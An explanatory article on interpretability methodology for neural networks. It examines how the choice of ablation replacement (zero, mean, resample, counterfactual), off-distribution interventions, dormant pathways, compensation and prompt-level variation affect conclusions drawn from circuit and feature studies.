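In five of the models, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at between 0.988 and 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Google's Gemma and 0.541 in GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2. Kryvosheieva and colleagues explain that average activations in the first five models were around 0.0001 or less, whereas those in GPT2-XL were often clearly different from zero.

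The near-perfect correlations are weak evidence that the choice of replacement doesn't matter, because the two methods used almost the same replacement value in those five models. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also describe their mean as an average over all units in all layers, so every unit apparently received the same value rather than its own average. If half the units averaged +3 and the other half −3, that shared value would be zero. Giving each unit its own mean might have produced quite different results.

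Their control makes the difference between the methods clearer. The researchers also ablated randomly chosen units, and averaged the accuracy losses over all seven models:

| | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 7.61 points | 1.68 points | 5.93 points |
| Mean ablation | 7.88 points | 5.82 points | 2.06 points |

Ablating the selected units causes nearly the same loss with either method. But the evidence that these units are special is that ablating them causes more loss than ablating random units, and this difference is almost two-thirds smaller under mean ablation. Since the two methods gave nearly identical results in five models, most of the change probably comes from GPT2-XL and Gemma. To account for the change, the loss from ablating random units in those two models would have to average about 14 points higher under mean ablation.

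When the mean is not close to zero, the two methods can disagree about whether a head drives a feature at all. An informal experiment with Gemma-2-2B, another small Google model, used a feature that became active when a word appeared for a second time. The experimenter ablated the heads in one layer singly and measured the change in the feature's activity:

| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
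| Head 3 | −57% | +7% |
| Head 0 | −19% | +4% |
| Head 6 | −12% | +1% |
| Head 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the main source of the feature's activity under zero ablation, but none of these heads seems to drive it under mean ablation. Head 3 may add a constant that keeps the feature active, while the variation in its output has little effect. Alternatively, setting a head's output to exactly zero may disrupt the network.

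A third possibility is that the mean may have preserved part of head 3's normal response to repetition, because all the sequences used for the average contained a repeated word. If so, head 3 could drive the feature even if mean ablation doesn't reduce the feature's activity. Averaging over sequences with no repeats would help to settle this. The result comes from one layer of one model, and even there the methods don't always conflict. Ablating head 6 reduced a second feature's activity by about 30 per cent under both methods.

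### The same pattern with different sizes

Different replacement values can produce the same broad pattern but different effect sizes. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use different neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each of 46 tasks, they selected the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons, then ablated them while the model performed a different task, either from the same domain or from another.

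Their main method was counterfactual. It replaced each neuron's activation with its value on a similar problem with a different answer, such as 86 + 16 instead of 86 + 15. In one of their six models, Qwen2.5-32B, they repeated the experiment with means and zeros. Each cell below gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on tasks from the same domain and then on tasks from other domains:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
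|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

With every replacement and in every domain, ablation harmed tasks from the same domain more than tasks from other domains. That supports Han and colleagues' main claim, at least for this model. But the size of the effect varies greatly, and for physical reasoning the counterfactual loss is about eight times the loss from mean ablation. Han and colleagues expected larger losses from the counterfactual method because it pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer.

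The order of the domains changes too. Zero ablation does the most damage within language, while the other two methods do the most damage within formal reasoning. The choice of replacement therefore affects which ability appears, from these figures, to depend most on a few specialised neurons.

The comparison also reuses the same neurons. Han and colleagues selected them with a score that multiplies the difference between a neuron's activations on the two versions of a problem by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. This score estimates the effect of a counterfactual replacement, so it favours neurons for which that replacement works well. A neuron with the same large output for both versions would score zero, even if setting that output to zero ruined the answer. The results show that the pattern survives when the replacement changes, but not that each method would have picked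 out the same neurons.

### When the inputs do not line up

Wang and colleagues could match their sentences word by word, which is much harder with long, open-ended answers. *Thinking Sparks!* examined models that write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics problem. These texts differ in length and subject, so the 200th word-piece may belong to algebra in one solution and a final check in another. An average at that position doesn't represent either stage.

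In a pilot test, the researchers used mean ablation on a small reasoning model as it solved problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. They ablated five heads that had become active after training for reasoning, and then five heads from the model's circuit before that training. Each ablation lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. Because mean ablation barely distinguished the two groups, they used zero ablation for their main experiments.

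Equal losses don't show that mean ablation failed, because the two groups may have been equally important. A method that produces a larger difference isn't necessarily more accurate. Zero ablation did produce unequal losses for groups of this kind on the same competition problems, but the loss was smaller for the "reasoning heads", contrary to what their name suggests. Ablating them lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, while ablating heads specific to the earlier model lowered it to 53.0. The numbers of heads ablated may have differed from those in the pilot, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

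Zero-ablating a third group of heads, which the researchers had identified from trivia questions, reduced the score to zero on all four benchmarks. These heads might perform a general computation that every answer requires, or later parts of the model might depend on their constant output. Zero ablation can't distinguish these possibilities, so the researchers treat a large drop in score only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them, not as a measure of what the heads normally contribute.

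### Damage from any change of the same size

Mean ablation changes the network's running computation, and the network may be fragile to any change at that point. Kousar and Zia (2026) designed a control for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. When mean ablation replaces a block's output *x* with its average *x̄*, it adds the change Δ = *x̄* − *x*. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. If Δ were (3, 0, −1), the control might add (−1, 3, 0). This change has the same overall size and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

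Kousar and Zia tested every block on 50,000 images. In the smallest version of MambaVision, which normally classifies 82.2 per cent of the images correctly, ablating one block lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled changes lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. The difference between real and shuffled ablation averaged −0.016 points over the 12 blocks, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.044 to +0.016.

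Damage depended heavily on where in the network the change was made. Ablating either of two blocks caused a change of about the same relative size, but the network lost 0.58 points in one case and 0.08 in the other. Ranking the blocks by mean ablation would therefore mostly show how fragile the network is at each location. Because the attention blocks always come after the Mamba blocks within a stage, the researchers couldn't tell whether the fragility came from the type of block or its position.

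The shuffling control can detect when ablation removes information. In DeiT-Small, an attention-only classifier, real ablation lowered performance by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled version. Shuffling can also be unusually harmful, because it can move large values into places that normally hold small ones. In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling lowered performance by 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control in MambaVision that kept each value in place but flipped signs at random, and got much the same result.

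They also caution that ablating a single MambaVision block does so little damage that any effect of lost information has to be small. Relative to the total damage, that effect was about as large in the smallest MambaVision as in Swin-T, an attention-only model with a similar layout, and several times larger in DeiT-Small.

Resample ablation ranked the 12 blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did (a rank correlation of 0.96), but it did significantly more damage in seven of them. Kousar and Zia expected the greater damage because a resampled activation typically differs from the original by about √2 times as much as the mean does, which matches the factor of two in the squared changes calculated earlier. Two replacements can agree closely on a ranking because both disturb the same fragile places, so their agreement alone doesn't show that the top-ranked blocks carry the most information.

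The content of the blocks mattered far more when the researchers ablated many at once. Setting all six attention blocks to their means lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the six individual losses. Shuffled changes to the same blocks lowered it by 7.8 points, even when the researchers used the same shuffle for all the blocks within a stage so that their effects could add up. Single-block tests had not revealed most of this effect, probably because the remaining blocks can make up for the loss of one.

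### When the choice changes the answer

Replacing a part's activity with its mean instead of zero makes little difference when that mean is close to zero. The choice of replacement value also matters less when the claim is only that one group of parts has a much larger effect than another, as in Han and colleagues' comparison between domains. But the choice can reverse the conclusion when a part has a large constant output, when the reference inputs share the property under study, or when the claim depends on the size of an effect.

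The choice of replacement for a head's output should depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the head helps the model tell which name is repeated, the best reference sentences differ from the test sentences only in that respect. If the claim is that the head is irrelevant, resampling is a stricter test than using the mean, because the head's output still varies. If the claim is that the network could work without the head's information, the replacement should be the optimal constant, since another constant might harm performance unnecessarily.

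If a head matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, an experimenter can investigate the difference by writing in half the mean, or the mean over a different set of texts, and checking whether the effect changes smoothly. A gradual change would suggest that later parts of the network use the constant, while an abrupt change would suggest a threshold. If there is a threshold, the experimenter can infer little from the zero and mean results about the values in between.

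## Whether the averaged state is one the network ever enters

Suppose an attention head outputs two numbers, and that its output is close to (4, 0) for half of the texts we test and close to (0, 4) for the other half. Mean ablation would send later layers the average, about (2, 2), which the head doesn't output for any of these texts.

Those layers may then do something they never do on a real text. Suppose one neuron fires when the first number exceeds 3, another fires when the second number does, and that every real text activates exactly one of them. At the average, (2, 2), neither fires, so a third neuron that fires only when both are silent does so for the first time. If the model then gives a wrong answer, the cause may be the third neuron rather than the loss of the head's information.

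Other replacement values can also put the network in a state it never normally enters. Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage to performance, but the head may never produce that value. Resample ablation uses a value the head produced on another input, but that value may not fit the rest of the network's activity. For example, if two heads always output the same number, either 0 or 1, resampling one of them can leave one at 0 and the other at 1. Jazayeri and Afraz raised the same concern about stimulating brains.

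### Measuring the distance from natural activations

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025), Grant, Han and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations from those that real inputs produce. They gave a talk on the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between two group averages to an activation. The researchers used it on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to change which items in a text the model links together.
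- **Sparse autoencoders** are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features. The researchers put the reconstructed activation in place of the original.
- **Distributed alignment search** (DAS) uses training to find a direction that carries some piece of information. The experimenter then copies the value along that direction from one input to another.

Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with those produced by an intervention, mainly using the earth mover's distance. This is the least average distance that the points in one set must move to form the other. If half the natural activations are 0 and half are 10, and an intervention sets all of them to 5, the two sets have the same mean but the distance between them is 5. Grant and colleagues subtracted from this measure the distance between two sets of natural activations, because even those never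 match exactly.

All three interventions moved activations away from natural ones, even mean-difference patching, which changes the model's behaviour as intended. The researchers did not test mean ablation itself, so their results don't show how far a plain average usually lies from natural activations.

### When the distance does no harm

An edited activation can be far from any natural one without affecting the output. In Grant and colleagues' simplest example, the next layer turns a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) into *a* − *b* and 2*a* − 2*b*. Adding the same amount to both numbers never changes the result, so (5, 3) and (105, 103) both give 2 and 4.

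An edit can also be harmless when it changes a number that the next layer uses. Suppose every text produces either the state (5, 4) or the state (2, 1), and the next layer responds only to whether the second number is positive. Copying the 1 into the first state gives (5, 1), which no text produces. The next layer responds the same way, because the second number is still positive.

Whether an edit is harmless depends on the claim being tested. Moving from (5, 3) to (105, 103) doesn't matter if the claim is about the layer's output, but it would if the claim were about the separate terms *a* and *b*, which are very different in the two states.

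### The right answer by an unused route

Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which mean-difference patching gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. Each input produces four numbers, *h*₁ to *h*₄, which feed three neurons:

neuron 1: 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5

neuron 2: *h*₂ − 0.5

neuron 3: *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄

A neuron outputs zero if its sum is negative. The network assigns an input to class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class contains two inputs. To turn B into A, the experimenter subtracts B's average state from A's and adds the result, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state:

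| State | Four numbers | Outputs of neurons 1, 2, 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B1 edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A1 and A2 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The network now assigns both edited states to class A. But B1 changes class only because of neuron 3, which is silent on every natural input, so this change doesn't show how the network normally represents class A.

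Grant and colleagues check the edits by moving each edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The network then no longer assigns it to A, which they take to confirm that the edit worked only by leaving the natural range. This may instead happen because a mixture of natural states can itself fall in a gap between them. In both cases the nearest mixture is the average of A1 and A2, and the last row of the table shows that the network doesn't assign even that average to A. The check also undoes the edit to B2, even though that edit worked through neuron 1, as A1 does.

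An edit may also have effects that appear only in some contexts. A larger version of the network has a third class, C, and an extra number that stands for the context. The network assigns the edited B1 to class A when that number is below 0.75 and to class C when it is higher. Without the edit, the number would have to exceed 1.25 to produce C. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would miss this change. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far an edit moves activations and try it in several contexts.

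### Training edits to stay close

Grant and colleagues' proposed remedy is to train interventions to stay near natural activations. DAS normally looks only for a direction that produces the right answers. They add a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss:

penalty = ½‖*e* − *m*‖² − ½cos(*e*, *m*)

Here *e* is the edited activation, and *m* is the average of natural activations from inputs that already have the property the edit should produce. The penalty is smaller when *e* is close to *m* and points in the same direction.

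In a Llama-based language model, a small penalty reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering the edits' success rate. The researchers then simulated activations for ten classes and trained with the penalty alone, applying it only to the directions that affected the answer. The distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the success rate stayed above 99 per cent. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, a larger distance was correlated with a lower success rate on such classes (*R*² = 0.73), but the runs used three training methods, and other differences between the methods could explain part of the correlation.

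The researchers acknowledge that the penalty reduces harmless distances as well as harmful ones and can't guarantee that no hidden route remains. Another problem is that the penalty's target is an average. In the small network above, *m* for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't assign to A. If natural activations form clusters, the penalty could pull edits into the gap between them.

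### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already shown how an edit can give the predicted answer by switching on a normally dormant pathway. The paper's simplest network turns an input *x* into the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals *x*. The output depends on the input only through the third number, because the first has no effect on the output and the second, which could affect it, is always 0.

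Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and copies in information from a run on 5. Copying the third number gives the state (1, 0, 5) and the output 5, as expected. But copying along a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, because the difference between the runs in the first number now also changes the second. The experimenter might conclude that this direction carries the input, although the third number, which normally carries it, hasn't changed.

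Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They trained a direction in one layer's neurons to represent which name came first. Copying activity along that direction from a sentence with the names reversed reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. Copying the activity of all the layer's neurons instead increased that preference by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5 per cent.

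In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the simplest network are arbitrary, because describing the same hidden state with different axes would make the mixed direction the one that carries the signal.

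Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. For small changes, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. If that held exactly in the GPT-2 case, the rest of the layer would contribute about −55 points. They found that DAS often picks out such parts because its usual training goal rewards a larger effect. Training it instead to match the effect of copying the whole state removed most of the excess. They suggest always reporting the whole-state effect as well, but say the comparison doesn't settle whether the excess is an illusion.

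A difference between two averages is less vulnerable to this problem. A dormant direction has almost the same value on every input, so its average is almost the same in both groups and subtracting one from the other nearly removes it. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that, under certain conditions, copying along a difference of means has about the same effect as copying the whole state. But a difference of means can still activate a silent neuron later in the network, as it did with neuron 3.

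To test whether such cases can be detected, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which edits depended on them. Among edits that gave the intended answer, two common measures of distance from natural activations were poor at identifying those that used a planted pathway. On a task about "he" and "she", the measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Edits that worked for the wrong reason were often closer to natural activations than genuine ones, so the distance that Grant and colleagues' remedy reduces is a weak indicator of harm.

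A test on later neurons worked better. Liu and Chen held each of these neurons within its range on natural inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test scored at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their normal range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

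The results confirm that trained searches will use a hidden pathway if an easy one exists. On the pronoun task, at least 81 per cent of DAS's successes relied mainly on planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5 per cent.

In unmodified models, however, at most 0.2 per cent of successful mean-difference edits depended heavily on out-of-range activity. This is reassuring about pathways that rely on such activity, but the same test detected at most 2.6 per cent of the planted pathways' successes when only the combination was unusual, so it can't show how common such combinations are. One restricted form of DAS did produce suspicious results in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of its 154 successes on a grammar task failed the test.

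### Later parts that compensate

An ablation can also mislead because later parts of the network react to it. Suppose one layer adds 4 to the right answer's score and a later layer adds 1. If the later layer adds 4 when the earlier one is ablated, the total falls only from 5 to 4. A researcher who predicted a fall would be right, but using the size of that fall to measure the ablated layer's normal contribution would underestimate it by three-quarters.

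McGrath and colleagues reported this kind of compensation in language models recalling facts (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They measured how strongly each layer pushed the model towards its preferred answer before and after ablating one attention layer, and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might therefore encourage backups. They also found that late layers normally reduce the score of the leading answer. If those layers reduce it less once an ablation has weakened the answer, this would also hide some of the damage.

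*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced some of the compensation to neurons in the final layer. In one case, the 1,000 neurons that changed most accounted for only about half of the layer's total change, which suggests that more than one mechanism is involved.

Compensation remains a problem in work from 2026. It probably hid much of the effect of ablating single blocks in MambaVision. Liu and Chen warn that it may also distort their test, because later layers can react when the experimenter limits a neuron's activity. Measuring each later layer's contribution before and after an ablation can reveal compensation that is not visible in the final answer.

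### Claims about what a network can do

Researchers can reasonably use an unnatural state to find out what a network can do. Grant and colleagues distinguish finding *a* pathway that does something from finding *the* pathway that does it. In Makelov and colleagues' simplest network, copying along the mixed direction changes the output from 1 to 5, even though no input uses that route. Liu and Chen also accept that unusual activity may not matter if the claim is only that a direction is sufficient to control behaviour.

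This protects a claim such as "adding this vector makes the model refuse these requests", but not the claim that the model normally refuses because of that vector, or that the vector will have the same effect in untested contexts.

Mean ablation is easier to interpret when the model succeeds than when it fails. If the model still answers correctly with a head fixed at its mean, it can do the task without that head's information about the input, even if the resulting state is unnatural. A failure is ambiguous because either the missing information or the unnatural state could have caused it.

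Yin and Steinhardt's conclusion about function-vector heads concerns how models normally work, so this defence doesn't cover it. But averaging randomly chosen heads reduced performance much less, so an averaged state isn't enough by itself to cause the drop they observed. The averages of function-vector heads could still be unusually disruptive.

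## Features and circuits tested on different kinds of input

Daniel Tan and Jacob Drori intervened on a learned feature, and the average effect over all their test sentences suggested that the model used it for the indirect-object task. But when they checked where the feature was active, they found that it was involved only if the repeated name came first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and not if the sentence began "When John and Mary".

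The average effect correctly showed that the feature influences the model's answers over that mixture of sentences, but it didn't show that the influence came from one word order. Tan gives no figures for this case in *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, but if the sentences were split evenly between the two orders, the effect in the first order would be twice the average. When a reader asked whether the feature's causal role was therefore spurious, Tan guessed that it wasn't, though he hadn't tested this rigorously.

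The result could also depend on the type of ablation. Suppose the feature's activation is 6 in the first order and 0 in the second, and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the right answer's score. Zero ablation lowers the score by 0.6 in the first order and leaves it unchanged in the second, an average fall of 0.3. Mean ablation sets the activation to the average, 3, in both orders, so the score falls by 0.3 in the first and rises by 0.3 in the second, an average change of zero. Mean ablation therefore creates an effect in sentences where the feature is normally inactive.

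### Function vectors

Eric Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors in 2023 as a compact way to capture a task that a model has picked up from examples. Yin and Steinhardt's function-vector heads take their name from this work. Researchers build a function vector in three steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that illustrate one task, such as giving a word's opposite, and average each attention head's output at the last word-piece.
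2. Score each head by the test that Yin and Steinhardt later used, writing its average into a run with mismatched examples. After "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean →", for instance, a high-scoring head makes "Dirty" more probable.
3. Add together the averages of the heads with the largest effects. The total is the function vector, and researchers can add it to the model's running computation on another prompt.

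Function vectors can still work on prompts worded differently from the ones they were extracted from, so many researchers have treated them as representing the underlying concept, such as "opposite".

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this idea by changing the format of the question. They used seven concepts, including opposites, synonyms and past tenses, with 50 prompts for each concept in each of three formats: open questions in English, open questions involving French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

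The researchers ranked the attention heads in two ways. The causal ranking used the score from step 2, averaged over all the concepts and formats. The other ranking ignored effects and compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head scored well if its outputs were more alike for prompts that shared a concept, whatever their format. This table shows how many heads appeared near the top of both rankings:

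| Heads taken from each ranking | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 28 | 6 | 39 | 13 |

The heads that most affect the answer are thus not the ones that represent concepts most consistently. The rankings by effect and by consistency overlap more further down. In the smaller Llama, which has 1,024 heads, the top 100 of each ranking shared 28 heads, while two random sets of 100 would share about ten.

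Opiełka and colleagues then compared the vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In the larger Llama, function vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered different concepts. The sums of outputs from the consistent heads, which the researchers call concept vectors, depended less on question type, with a corresponding average of 0.55.

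One test shows that function vectors carry the language or format of their source prompts as well as the concept. The researchers gave the larger Llama a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French, ending with "salty". Without intervention, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. Adding the function vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions made the beginnings of French words more likely, including those of French opposites, and the vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors from the three formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points.

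The causal heads were the same across formats. When the researchers wrote averages from open questions into multiple-choice prompts, they found the same causal heads and none of the concept heads. Testing which heads matter would therefore suggest that the model works the same way in each format, although comparing those heads' outputs would suggest that it works differently.

Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the task. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect a task that other heads carry out, or may be a backup. If they are a backup, testing them while the causal heads still work would underestimate what they can do.

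### Circuits for single prompts

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging over many prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for whole tasks with circuits for single prompts. They used five models and six tasks, with 1,000 prompts per task. The tasks included addition, logic puzzles, the indirect-object task and school science questions.

For each prompt, they estimated the effect of every part of the model and kept the top 10 per cent as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. They did this twice, first with attention heads and whole blocks of neurons as the parts, and then with each neuron in those blocks as a part.

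Li and Subramani measured two properties. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur from prompt to prompt, so they calculated how much of each prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. A circuit is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating another task's circuit does. With their main method of estimating effects, they found:

| | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
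| Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks are consistent but hardly specific to any one task. Ablating the circuit for addition may damage the model's arithmetic only because it damages almost everything. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts. Fourteen were blocks of neurons and three were heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which has nothing to do with any particular task.

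Neuron circuits have the opposite problem, because few of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit recur in half of the other prompts' circuits. The circuits are specific to their tasks, except in the indirect-object task, where the neuron circuit could be removed without any loss of accuracy. Li and Subramani also tried sparse-autoencoder features in one model, and these behaved much like neurons. Their main experiments used zero ablation, and they report that their conclusions held with mean ablation.

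Even if a circuit is consistent, the size of its effect may vary, since a head could be in the top 10 per cent for every prompt and still matter ten times as much for one as for another. The consistency figure also depends on how many prompts' circuits a part must appear in to count as part of the task's circuit. When Li and Subramani required a part to appear in all of them, the task's circuit covered on average only 38.5 per cent of the heads and blocks in a prompt's circuit.

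Li and Subramani used two methods of estimating effects, and changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. They measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. For heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23. The main method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

### Circuits for common and rare words

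Two circuits can have different parts and still do the same thing. If information can reach the output by route P or route Q, and either is enough alone, a search that removes unnecessary connections one at a time will delete whichever route it tests first and keep the other. If it keeps P for common words and Q for rare words, a researcher may conclude that the model processes the two kinds of word differently.

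Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for this error in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, for instance by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occurred in the training data, and added a control set that mixed common and rare words in their natural proportions. They searched for a circuit three times per model in each condition, which gave 75 circuits in all.

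The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this difference "phantom specialization" because it suggested specialised machinery for rare words that other tests did not support. Connections found in only one band also improved performance in the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could also replace those from another. Even repeated searches within one band, with the same task and kind of word, produced different circuits.

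The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The tests then detected differences in both the structure and function of the circuits.

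This makes the negative result on word frequency more convincing, but it doesn't rule out small differences. The researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for a circuit in its own band. If a circuit had a 10-point advantage on one word in ten and none on the rest, its average advantage would be 1 point, and the test would probably miss it.

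Testing can also hide how much a circuit leaves out. This search returns a circuit as a list of connections, but many researchers test it by keeping every outgoing connection of any part that appears in the list. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the listed connections. With so many extra connections, quite different circuits can all appear to work well. The team also warns that the choice between zero, mean and resample ablation may change which circuit a search finds.

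Their results suggest another interpretation of Li and Subramani's neuron circuits. If many neurons can do the same job, small differences between prompts could change which ones reach the top 10 per cent, even if the model's method stays the same. To test this, researchers could ablate the neurons chosen for one prompt and measure the damage on another prompt from the same task.

### When activation and sensitivity vary together

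An average effect can also mislead when a feature's activation and its influence per unit of activation both vary with the prompt. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) separates these two sources of variation for sparse autoencoder features.

Guo and colleagues give an example from Google's Gemma-2-9B. Setting one feature to zero raised the probability of "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak" from 34.9 to 40.3 per cent. The same ablation raised "Arabic" by 1.4 percentage points in a sentence about Lebanon and "Italian" by 0.7 in one about Italy. They chose this case after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the variation but doesn't show how common it is.

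To separate the sources, let *z* be the feature's activation on a prompt and *s* its sensitivity, meaning how much the outcome would rise if *z* rose slightly, per unit of the rise. Setting the feature to zero changes the outcome by approximately −*zs*. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

average effect ≈ −E[*z*]E[*s*] − Cov(*z*, *s*)

The first term is what we would predict from a typical activation and a typical sensitivity. The second corrects that prediction if sensitivity tends to be higher or lower when the feature is more active. Guo and colleagues calculate both terms at each position in the text and add them up.

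Suppose a feature is active on one prompt in ten, and the outcome is more sensitive to it on those prompts:

| | Share of prompts | Activation | Sensitivity | Effect of zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 10% | 10 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Silent | 90% | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The average effect is −0.5. The mean activation is 1 and the mean sensitivity is 0.14, so the first term contributes only −0.14 and the covariance contributes the other −0.36. Multiplying the two averages would underestimate the size of the effect by almost three-quarters.

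If each unit of activation had the same effect on every prompt, *s* would be constant and the covariance would be zero. A nonzero covariance therefore shows that the effect per unit depends on the prompt, which contradicts context-independence. However, a covariance of zero doesn't establish context-independence. If the sensitivity in the table were 0.5 on every prompt, the covariance would be zero, but zeroing the feature would still have an effect of 5 on some prompts and no effect on others.

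A covariance can also appear when the total effect is constant. Suppose an attention head outputs +1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", and each output adds 1 to the right name's score. Zeroing the head always lowers that score by 1. But if the two answers are equally common, the mean activation is zero and the whole effect appears as covariance. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only prompts with the same task, answer and length.

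Mean ablation changes the activation by *μ* − *z*, which averages zero if *μ* comes from the same prompts and positions. The first term of the formula then disappears, so the average effect is entirely covariance, at least for changes small enough for the approximation to hold. In the name-order example, every unit of activation had the same effect, 0.1, so the covariance was also zero and mean ablation had no average effect.

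Guo and colleagues tested four models on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. Each estimate below concerns one feature on one task under zero ablation:

| | Estimates | Covariance larger than first term | Covariance reverses the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 52% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 39% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 17% | 4% |

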